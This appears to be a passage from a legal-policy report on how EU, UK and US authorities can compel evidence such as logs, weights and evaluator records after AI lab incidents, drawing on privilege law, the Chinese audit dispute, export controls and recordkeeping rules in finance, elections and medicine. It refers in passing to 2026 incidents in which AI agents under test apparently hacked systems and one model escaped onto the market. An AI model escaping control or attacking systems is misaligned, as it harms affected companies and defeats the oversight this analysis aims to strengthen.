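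Experts appointed by the Commission are a more dependable source, because they must keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission. Qualified experts may be hard to find. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts would count against METR and Apollo but would not automatically exclude them. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, who are mostly academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission's own technical staff is small. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

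The authorised representative is the only outside custodian with clear duties under these rules. Article 54 generally requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and give the AI Office all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. For the most capable models, the documentation includes evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. It does not include weights, raw logs or staff messages, so a representative that meets all its duties could still have little that would help reconstruct an incident.

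### Broader powers over AI products

The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are products built with models. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, give national authorities more conventional inspection powers. Article 74 entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, where relevant and necessary. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

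The Digital Omnibus left Articles 54, 74, 78, 91, 92 and 101 unchanged, but it gave the AI Office new powers over systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own models. The Office can now enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order the company to retain data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

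These powers also apply only to the company that provides or uses the system. Inspectors could copy a developer's correspondence with its evaluator, but the new power of entry does not cover the evaluator's offices. An evaluator that runs a product for its own tests might count as a "deployer", the Act's term for a professional user, but the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same business as the provider. A national authority would have to pursue other deployers.

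A retention order for ChatGPT might cover test logs of its underlying model. OpenAI could object if the AI Office was really investigating the model and using the product rules as a shortcut. The new powers also have limited use for now, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system type.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

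OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about that summer's incidents before the public heard of them, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent requests for information.

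The Commission's statements strongly suggest that these were formal requests under Article 91. In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules, and sent Requests for Information" on security, external evaluation and monitoring. She did not name the companies in the speech, but dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that she had already confirmed in an interview that both had received requests.

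The first requests, dated August 29, were almost certainly made under Article 91, although that sentence from her speech does not mention it. It is the article that lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, and the Act provides for a "simple request", which the recipient may ignore, only for AI systems. Mondaq also describes the first requests as formal and legally binding. The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic should remove any doubt, because Article 91 requires each request to state its legal basis.

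Virkkunen told ECO about two rounds of questions. The first covered security, monitoring and how companies had used outside experts to test their models. The AI Office could learn from the answers which evaluators might hold useful records. The second round, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6, covered how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Some press reports date the questions about incidents to October, but Virkkunen's account is more direct evidence.

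The companies may be able to refuse some questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not force a company to give answers that amounted to admitting an infringement. The company still had to supply facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, OpenAI could decline to say whether its safeguards were unlawful but would have to produce the alerts.

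A more serious objection is that the Act may not cover the incidents. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were under test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading is sensible as policy, but the text supports it less clearly, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. If the companies are right, the AI Office may have no power to demand logs about an unreleased model, though it could still investigate released ones.

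Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a step toward a fine, but it would give the AI Office little new access to evidence, since the office can already use Articles 91 and 92.

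### Which lawyers European privilege covers

Neither the implementing rules nor the AI Office's new powers over products mention legal privilege. The closest guidance comes from competition cases.

In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), officials investigating a suspected zinc cartel wanted documents that a British company said contained legal advice. The regulation authorising the inspection did not mention privilege, but the Court of Justice held that it still protected lawyers' confidential correspondence, because all the member states did so in some form. The protection applies only if the correspondence concerns the client's rights of defence and is with an independent lawyer (not the client's employee) who is entitled to practise in a member state.

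The Court confirmed the rule on employed lawyers in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010). Officials inspecting offices near Manchester had copied two emails between a manager and Akzo Nobel's in-house competition lawyer. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, whose rules protected his independence. The Court still refused to protect the emails, reasoning that a lawyer who depends on an employer for a living cannot be as independent as one in an outside firm.

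In 2007, at an earlier stage of the same dispute, a lower EU court ruled that papers a company prepares before consulting a lawyer can be privileged even if it never sends them, but only if it wrote them exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence. A forensic report that also tells engineers what to repair would probably fail this test. The test is much stricter than the American one in *Kellogg Brown & Root*, under which legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes.

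The Court of Justice has not decided how these rules apply to the AI Act. It would probably recognise some form of privilege, because it did so in the 1982 case, which also concerned a law that did not mention privilege. In tax cases since 2022, the Court has based the protection partly on the right to private communications in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and in 2024 it said this covers legal advice in any area of law. A developer could therefore argue that advice under the AI Act is protected even before it has anything to defend itself against. That argument would be weaker for advice from lawyers who do not practise under European professional titles, because another 2024 ruling, on tax reporting, confined the special protection to those who do.

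National authorities enforcing Article 74 would normally apply their own country's privilege rules, and some countries protect communications with in-house lawyers. A Dutch authority might therefore be unable to read an in-house lawyer's email that the Commission could demand.

### A file held by American counsel

If the developer's legal memo came from a San Francisco law firm whose lawyers cannot practise in any EU country, it would fail the test in *AM & S*, even if it were confidential and strongly protected in California. The AI Office could not use Article 91 to order the law firm to produce the memo, but it could order the developer to do so, since a developer can normally obtain its own legal file.

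The developer could best respond that the AI Office does not need the memo. Article 91 covers information necessary to check compliance, and the logs and incident records are usually better evidence of compliance than a lawyer's opinion on liability. The developer could also argue that the Charter should protect a client's correspondence with any qualified lawyer. That argument is reasonable, but no Court of Justice ruling supports it yet.

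The same file probably contains the incident records, which are not privileged in the EU either. European authorities might also be able to obtain the forensic report if the forensic firm wrote it for the American lawyers. A developer expecting a European inquiry could hire an independent European law firm and have future reports written for that firm, but sending it the old memo would probably not protect the memo.

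The result for the memo depends on who wrote it:

| Author of the memo | Before the European Commission | Under English law |
|---|---|---|
| American outside lawyer | Probably not protected | Protected |
| In-house lawyer, even with a European qualification | Not protected under *Akzo* | Protected |
| Independent lawyer entitled to practise in the EU | Protected if it concerns the developer's defence | Protected |
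| British outside lawyer with no right to practise in the EU | Probably not protected since Brexit | Protected |

### What English law protects

In English law, legal advice privilege covers advice from in-house and foreign lawyers, but the courts define the client narrowly. In *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England (No 5)* (2003), creditors of a collapsed bank wanted documents that Bank of England staff had prepared for an official inquiry. The Court of Appeal treated only the small unit that the Bank had set up to deal with its lawyers as the client, so papers written by other employees were not covered by that privilege, even if they were meant for the lawyers.

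In an AI inquiry, *Upjohn* protects what an engineer tells the company's lawyers under American law. In England, her account might be unprotected unless she was among the people authorised to seek legal advice for the company. In 2016, in litigation over a Royal Bank of Scotland share issue, a High Court judge ruled that notes of interviews with employees were not privileged. The bank had conducted the interviews after receiving American subpoenas and wanted the judge to apply American privilege law, but he applied English law.

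A separate English protection, litigation privilege, can cover such notes, along with work by outside experts. It applies only if the company reasonably expects adversarial proceedings and the document's main purpose is to conduct, avoid or settle them. *Serious Fraud Office v Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation* (2018) concerned a mining company that had hired lawyers and forensic accountants after a whistleblower alleged corruption. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, demanded the interview notes and the accountants' work. A High Court judge ordered the company to produce most of the material, but the Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege covered it. The appeal judges thought companies investigate suspected bribery largely because they fear prosecution, so finding out what had happened was not really a separate purpose. They also criticised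 *Three Rivers* but said only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

An AI developer would find it harder to use this reasoning, because it would want a technical explanation of the incident anyway. A British regulator that was still only gathering facts might also argue that no adversarial proceedings were in prospect.

*Sports Direct International v Financial Reporting Council* (2020) is the most useful English case for a regulator seeking existing records. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, was investigating an audit of the retailer Sports Direct and demanded documents from the retailer. Sports Direct withheld emails to and from its lawyers, along with their attachments. The Court of Appeal ruled that emailing a pre-existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged, so Sports Direct had to produce the pre-existing attachments. The same rule applies in American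 law.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the regulator on the emails themselves. It rejected a lower court's view that giving privileged material to a regulator for a confidential investigation did not really infringe privilege, and held that a regulator can demand such material only if Parliament has overridden the privilege, either expressly or by necessary implication. In the hypothetical case, a British regulator could therefore obtain the developer's alerts and tickets, but not its lawyers' advice about them.

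English law also gives shared privileged documents more protection than American law does. A company can show one to a regulator or evaluator in confidence, for a limited purpose, and still withhold it from others. But people suing in the United States could argue that the company had waived privilege under American law by sharing it.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has no compulsory powers, so it cannot order a developer to provide model weights or logs, or fine one for refusing. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government said when founding it in 2023 that it was not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement and can limit or end that access.

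The institute is part of government, but it is better understood as a custodian of evidence. It holds transcripts from its pre-release tests of models, which could help show what a developer knew. A British regulator could ask for them, but the institute's agreement with the developer may restrict what the institute can share.

Other British authorities can compel evidence in cases within their remit. When investigating serious fraud, the Serious Fraud Office can order anyone with relevant information, including an evaluator, to produce documents. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, can also require information from third parties when investigating certain suspected breaches. Neither has a general power to investigate unsafe models. If a model attacked a British company during a test and nobody had committed fraud or mishandled personal data, both might lack grounds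 to demand the evaluator's logs.

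## What happens when the custodian is in another country?

An American court can usually make a developer retrieve its own records from abroad. Evidence that only a foreign custodian holds is harder to get, especially if the custodian's government forbids it to cooperate. Citing such a ban, Chinese accounting firms kept their audit papers from American inspectors for more than a decade. The inspectors got access only after Congress threatened to shut the firms' clients out of American stock markets.

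### The Chinese audit papers

After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. A foreign firm must also give the SEC, on request, the work papers that record what it checked and found.

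Many Chinese companies listed shares in New York, but their auditors kept the audit papers in China. In 2009 China's securities regulator ruled that, without its approval, foreign authorities could not inspect Chinese auditors and papers containing state secrets could not leave the country. A year later the Chinese authorities refused access to the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, according to Clifford Chance's *SEC Releases a Provisional List of Companies* (2022).

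The dispute reached an American court in the case of Longtop, a Chinese technology company worth about $1.1 billion. Deloitte's Shanghai firm resigned as its auditor in May 2011 after finding signs of fraud. The SEC subpoenaed the firm's papers five days later, received nothing, and in September asked a federal court to enforce the subpoena (SEC 2011). Deloitte replied that Chinese law forbade it to comply. The SEC paused the case to negotiate with Chinese officials, but the talks had failed by January 2013, according to Courthouse News.

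In the meantime the SEC had opened an administrative case against five Chinese firms, including affiliates of all the "Big Four" accounting networks, over nine clients it was investigating for possible fraud (SEC, 2012). One of those clients had bought a company for $27 million. The company's main asset, know-how for an algae-based drink, had cost $8,600 five months earlier. The client gave the SEC all the documents the agency requested, except some the client claimed were privileged, and never mentioned Chinese law. Its auditor, Dahua, would not hand over the papers showing whether it had tested the know-how's value.

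The firms said they were willing to produce the papers but that Chinese law prevented it. Chinese officials had told them at a meeting in October 2011 that they could not give papers directly to foreign regulators and would face penalties if they did so without permission.

Administrative judge Cameron Elliot ruled against the firms in January 2014 in the SEC's *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014). He held that a firm wilfully refuses a request if it knows about it and chooses not to comply, so acting in good faith is no defence. Good faith could affect the penalty, but he didn't find any. The firms had registered with the PCAOB and kept taking American-listed clients, knowing that they might have to break one country's law or the other's. He wrote that they showed "gall" in asking to be excused because they had invested in that business.

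Elliot barred the Big Four affiliates from auditing American-listed companies for six months. The SEC's lawyers had wanted a permanent bar, but Elliot accepted that the firms had acted out of fear of Chinese law and had not meant to defraud anyone. He only censured Dahua, which had already left the American market. The firms' expert had warned that investors could lose $209 billion if the firms' clients could not find new auditors and were delisted. Elliot thought this unrealistic because several firms in the United States and Hong Kong had audited Chinese companies and produced their papers without complaint.

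His bar never took effect. The four firms appealed to the SEC's commissioners, and by then China's securities regulator was collecting papers from the firms and passing them to the SEC. It also supplied many Longtop papers, so the SEC and Deloitte asked the court to drop that case, according to the SEC (2014). In February 2015 the four firms settled for $500,000 each and agreed to follow set procedures for SEC requests over the next four years. If a firm failed again, the SEC could impose an automatic six-month bar on some of its audit work (SEC, 2015).

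The papers arrived after the firms' hearing in the summer of 2013, so the threat of a bar probably helped. But the papers came through the Chinese regulator, which could stop sending them, and they covered only particular investigations. The PCAOB still could not carry out routine inspections, and its negotiations with China stalled at the end of 2015.

### The delisting threat

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 put pressure on the auditors' clients. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

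The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. Fifteen firms there had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total (PCAOB, 2021). Chinese authorities had insisted on reviewing papers before the inspectors saw them. According to *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021), the PCAOB had met similar legal requirements elsewhere and reached workable agreements with more than 20 other authorities.

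In August 2022 China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete papers, keep what it needed, and question everyone involved. The board then tested whether China would honour these terms. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The board deliberately chose some audits of the kinds of client that China had previously treated as too sensitive, such as large state-owned companies. It also asked to take away two batches of documents, and received both on time. On December 15 the board withdrew its finding (PCAOB, 2022). An AI regulator could test a foreign evaluator's promise of access in the same way, by asking for the files the evaluator would be most reluctant to release.

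The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on these firms in May 2023. That November it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. The board reconsiders its access at least once a year, and its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no findings in effect. In November 2026 the board reorganised its enforcement staff and created a unit for international cases, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

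The PCAOB credits the 2020 law for its access. It has an interest in praising a law that gave it more leverage, but the timing supports its claim, since China had obstructed inspectors for more than a decade and agreed to let them in about 20 months after the law passed. The SEC's earlier cases had threatened accounting firms that could not change Chinese policy and risked punishment at home if they defied it. Delisting threatened companies that mattered to the Chinese government, which could end the threat by admitting the inspectors.

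This approach also put investors at risk over a dispute they could not control, and some companies left rather than give access to their papers. Five of China's largest state-owned companies quit the New York Stock Exchange during the dispute, according to Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog's milestone ends uncertainty*. Their departure may have made the agreement easier for China to accept.

The FTC has no similar power to keep a model off the market because a foreign evaluator withholds its logs. A licensing law such as Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would come closer to providing that power. A regulator could also decide in advance which custodians it will accept. In February 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves wireless devices for sale, withdrew recognition from four testing laboratories in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws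 Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by 'Foreign Adversary'* (2026). The FCC was worried about the laboratories' ties to the Chinese government, not about access to their records, but an AI regulator could similarly accept tests only from evaluators whose files it can inspect.

### When foreign law forbids production

Elliot could largely avoid deciding whether Chinese law excused the firms, because he was ruling on who may practise before the SEC, not ordering anyone to produce documents. A court that orders documents to be produced has to take foreign law more seriously. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*. People injured in a plane crash in Iowa had sued two French aircraft makers and asked for documents. The companies replied that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which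 courts request evidence through foreign authorities, and that French law made it a crime to supply the documents any other way.

The Court held that the treaty was optional and that a foreign secrecy law does not take away an American court's power to order production. Before ordering it, a judge should consider how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States and whether there is another way to get it. The judge should also compare the harm to each country's interests. Four of the nine justices thought courts should normally try the treaty first.

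Courts have enforced such orders even against companies with close ties to a foreign state. In *Richmark Corp. v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld fines of $10,000 a day against a Chinese state-run company that cited China's secrecy laws in refusing to disclose its assets. Good faith can still reduce the penalty. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not have dismissed the lawsuit of a company that had made serious efforts to produce records but could not do so because of Swiss banking secrecy.

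Suppose the evaluator in the invented case is in Shanghai. Most of the *Aérospatiale* factors would favour ordering production of the test logs, because they are important evidence about an American company's model and a regulator can specify them by date and version. But another factor is whether the regulator could get the logs another way. If the developer kept a copy or has a contractual right to them, a judge will probably ask why the regulator did not order the developer to produce them. A 2021 Chinese law also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. An American judge could order production anyway, but an evaluator with no business or property in the United States might ignore the order.

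The FTC can serve a civil investigative demand abroad, and the federal court in Washington can enforce it if the recipient has enough connection with the United States. Apollo Research, which started in London, would have trouble denying that connection if the demand concerned its work at OpenAI. European data-protection law could complicate a demand for transcripts that contain personal data, because under that law a foreign order is not by itself a sufficient reason to send such data abroad. Removing names and other identifying details should often solve that problem.

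A foreign government's evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would normally be immune from an American court's order, so the FTC would have to ask the British government for the institute's transcripts. Securities regulators have a multilateral agreement for such requests. An SEC lawyer testified in the Chinese auditors' case that he had obtained documents that way before, once after "a number of months". AI regulators have no well-established equivalent.

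### Records on a foreign server

In 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft gave investigators the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. In 2016 the Second Circuit ruled that warrants under the Stored Communications Act did not apply to data stored abroad. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it as moot after Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

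Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act covers companies that offer messaging services, such as email, and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. These include Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, as well as a foreign host if American courts have jurisdiction over it. The Act does not cover an evaluator storing its own test logs, or a law firm or forensic firm keeping its own case files. It might cover an escrow agent that sells online storage to the public, but it would not cover one that keeps encrypted drives in a vault.

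The Act did not change what kind of legal order investigators need, so it mainly helps prosecutors, who can get criminal warrants. If a developer has stored its weights with a cloud host in Dublin, the FTC would still do better to request them from the developer, and the server's location should make little difference.

The Act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Britain has such an agreement, but British investigators may not use it to target American companies or people in the United States. They therefore could not use it to get an American developer's own logs from its cloud host.

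### Export controls

Sometimes a developer cannot legally send its weights to a foreign custodian. The Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the unpublished weights of the most capable models, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

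The Commerce Department then applied the regulations to two models, notifying Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were now subject to export controls, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models. Two weeks later the government let the company provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (CNA).

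The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. For those 18 days, sending the weights to an evaluator in London would apparently have required one. The episode also shows how quickly such a restriction can appear. A developer that had promised to deposit weights abroad could become unable to do so, perhaps just when an incident had made the deposit important.

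Some limits apply without a special order. A developer generally needs a licence to send unpublished American weights to an embargoed country or to a company on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List. When the department controls a technology, showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so an evaluator in California might have to keep some of its staff away from a controlled model. But a developer can usually store strongly encrypted files on a foreign server without this counting as an export, as long as nobody else has the key and the server is not in Russia, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The exception would not cover weights held by an escrow agent that could decrypt them.

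Export controls could also put a developer in a similar position to the Chinese auditors. The AI Office can ask for access to a model's weights and fine a developer that refuses. If the Commerce Department had placed export controls on the model, the developer might need an American licence to comply, and the EU might not accept the lack of one as an excuse.

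## How do other industries open or close custodians' records to regulators?

Financial regulators have often required outside record-keepers to promise access before any dispute begins. In American medicine, Congress instead closed certain safety reports to regulators and courts, hoping that hospitals would then report more of their mistakes. But the law leaves original records open, and a hospital cannot hide one by sending a copy to an outsider.

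### A promise filed with the regulator

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires American stockbrokers to keep many of their records, usually for three or six years. If an outside company prepares or stores them, that company must file a written undertaking with the SEC. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires the company to acknowledge that the records belong to the broker, let SEC staff examine them during business hours, and promptly supply copies. The broker must produce the records too. The SEC can therefore request them from either company without first arguing about who controls them or what the contract between the companies allows.

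The arrangement became harder to apply when brokers moved their records to the cloud, because a cloud host, unlike a traditional record-keeper, often cannot give an inspector access to its customer's files. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that brokers had trouble getting hosts to sign the undertaking because, in many cases, the broker controlled access to the records.

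In October 2022 the SEC adopted a milder version of the promise for such hosts. The host promises not to obstruct the SEC, or a trustee winding up a failed broker, and to help them examine and download the records as far as it can. This version is available only if the broker can reach its records without the host's help. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a host that must first decrypt or transfer the files still has to make the original promise.

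The same amendments made brokers less dependent on outsiders in two other ways. Brokers previously had to give a third party the means to download their electronic records for regulators. Many worried that this created a security risk, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. A senior executive may now do this instead, but an executive is a weaker safeguard if the broker itself is obstructing an inquiry. The SEC also abolished an option to leave in escrow the information needed to find and open records, according to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). Brokers must now give that information to regulators promptly on request.

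Undertakings do not help with records that never reach the record-keeper. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business on their own phones and the firm had not kept the messages. The SEC could penalise the firm for this failure without proving what the missing messages contained. The same power would be very useful to an AI regulator facing deleted test logs.

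A similar rule could require an evaluator or cloud host that stores a developer's logs to file an undertaking with the regulator. But Rule 17a-4 works because other rules list the records a broker must keep. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to keep hardly any raw records, so legislators would first have to write such a list. The undertaking would also be a poor fit for an evaluator's notes, because it treats the records as the client's property, and an independent evaluator should probably own its notes.

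### Access written into suppliers' contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators access to technology suppliers through the suppliers' contracts with banks and insurers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the financial company and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (EUR-Lex). The contract must also let them copy relevant documents on site if those documents are critical to the supplier's operations. Every technology contract must require the supplier to cooperate with the authorities and provide for the return of the customer's data if the supplier goes bankrupt.

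The supervisor is not a party to the contract, so it may have to enforce these terms through the bank. The act adds direct powers over the most important suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). The authorities identified them from registers of contracts that financial companies must maintain (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). AI regulators have no such register showing who holds each developer's evidence.

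A designated supplier that refuses to produce documents or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. Inspectors may visit a supplier's premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. But the EU can also threaten a supplier's access to the EU market, as the United States threatened access to its own market in the dispute over Chinese audit papers. National authorities can make financial companies drop a supplier that opposes an inspection. Those companies may also use a designated foreign supplier only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year.

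Suppliers serve many customers, so giving one customer's supervisor unrestricted access could expose another customer's secrets. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called the act's wording "very troublesome". The act lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if access would affect other customers' rights. METR would need a similar provision, since it holds confidential material about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

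This model could fill the gap in the AI Act, which gives the AI Office no power over evaluators. The EU could require every developer to include a clause in its evaluation contracts giving the AI Office a right of access. But unlike a bank, which needs computers, a developer can often manage without an outside evaluator. If evaluation remained voluntary, a developer could avoid the clause by not hiring an evaluator.

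### Voting-machine code in escrow

North Carolina adopted an escrow rule after electronic voting machines lost more than 4,000 votes in a 2004 election. The state's *Voting systems* statute requires each vendor to deposit its software with an independent escrow agent approved by the state elections board. The deposit must include the source code, the program that runs on the machines, the scripts that build that program from the code, and full documentation.

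Commercial escrow agreements usually release the deposit only after a specified failure. Under North Carolina law, a county that bought voting machines likewise receives the source code if the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to repair the software. But a separate provision lets the elections board, the state's technology department, the chairs of recognised political parties and the purchasing county examine the deposit without waiting for a failure. An AI regulator would need both rights. An incident may leave the developer solvent and its model in use, in which case a release clause tied to bankruptcy would not take effect.

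The state soon lost some suppliers because of the rule. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, asked a court to shield it from criminal penalties for failing to comply, arguing that its machines contained Microsoft software it had no right to hand over. The judge refused. The Register (2005) thought Diebold's explanation seemed disingenuous, and *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson, 2005) reports that the law expressly covered other companies' code. The elections board certified Diebold anyway, but the company withdrew later that December, saying no vendor could comply with the letter of the law. Another vendor, Sequoia, had also withdrawn. That left only Election Systems & Software, which said it would comply, according to VotersUnite's *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*.

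An AI developer could raise Diebold's objection about licensed software, customers' data or an evaluator's proprietary tests. A rule could address this by letting the developer deposit its own material and name the owner of anything missing. North Carolina also had leverage because its counties were buying the machines for use in the state. A government that buys AI services could set a similar condition without passing a general AI law, though some developers might decline the contract.

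### The fight over trading code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, tried and failed to gain access to automated trading firms' source code. Its proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), responded to the use of automated systems in over 60% of futures trading. Firms would have had to keep a repository of their code, with a history of material changes. The agency's ordinary record-keeping rule would have covered the code, so any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected it on request, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*.

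Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable property and that hackers might steal it from the government. Some thought the rule was unconstitutional. Others said that people often cannot tell from code alone why a system misbehaved, a point that also applies to model weights. At a public meeting in June 2016, participants suggested that log files could help show whether market data, a changed setting or the code had triggered a trade.

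The duty to preserve code met less resistance than the power to inspect it. MFA, a trade group for investment funds, supported keeping the code and a record of changes but opposed the "repository". Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted the CFTC to be able to investigate market disruptions afterward.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) softened the agency's first proposal. Firms would have to keep code, change records and logs for five years, but only those they already produced in the ordinary course of business. To see them, staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" for market oversight approved by the commissioners. The agency could inspect the material at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection. It expected the revised rules to cover about 120 firms, whereas some critics had feared that the first version would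 cover thousands.

The commissioners released this version by two votes to one, according to FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo (2016) dissented, pointing out that the CFTC could already subpoena source code. A subpoena lets the owner contest its scope and timing or claim privilege, and he thought a special call would remove those options. He saw no gain in speed, since both needed a vote of the commissioners. He also objected that a trading firm would be held responsible for code owned by its software suppliers, who had already said they would not hand it over.

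Giancarlo doubted that the government could keep the code safe, citing the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another agency. The proposal mentioned offline inspection only as an option for staff, and he wanted the rule to guarantee such precautions.

He became the agency's chairman in 2017, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020, under his successor, the commissioners withdrew it by three votes to two. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejects making firms produce source code without a subpoena. Rostin Behnam, one of the two who voted against withdrawal, argued that disliking a few ideas was no reason to abandon the rest. The agency instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges. The withdrawal ended both the disputed plan to let the agency inspect code and logs and the proposed duty to preserve them.

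An AI regulator could avoid that outcome by first seeking a preservation duty, then using its existing powers to obtain what developers have preserved. Giancarlo was right that the chance to object is valuable, although the SEC's long dispute with Covington shows that objections can take a long time. His worry about theft is probably more serious for model weights than for trading code, because a thief who copies the weights has a working model. Inspection on the developer's or evaluator's machines would address much of that worry.

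### Reports that regulators may not see

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It recommended legal protection for people who reported and studied those errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

To use the act, a hospital sets up an internal system for collecting safety information and sends the information to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. Material that the hospital prepares for the organisation and reports to it becomes "patient safety work product", as do the organisation's own analyses and the deliberations inside the hospital's system. With narrow exceptions, such as for evidence of a crime, neither people suing the hospital nor regulators can obtain this material, even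 with a subpoena. Showing a document to an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, but under the act a hospital's report is protected because the hospital sends it to an outside organisation.

The act does not protect medical records, billing information or any other original record of a patient or provider. Nor does it protect information that exists separately from the safety system, even if a copy is reported. Originals are therefore treated much as they are under *Fisher*. However, the act gives the outside organisation an unusual protection of its own. A court normally cannot make it produce even unprotected material unless whoever seeks the material identifies it specifically and cannot get it elsewhere, so a regulator would have to try the hospital first.

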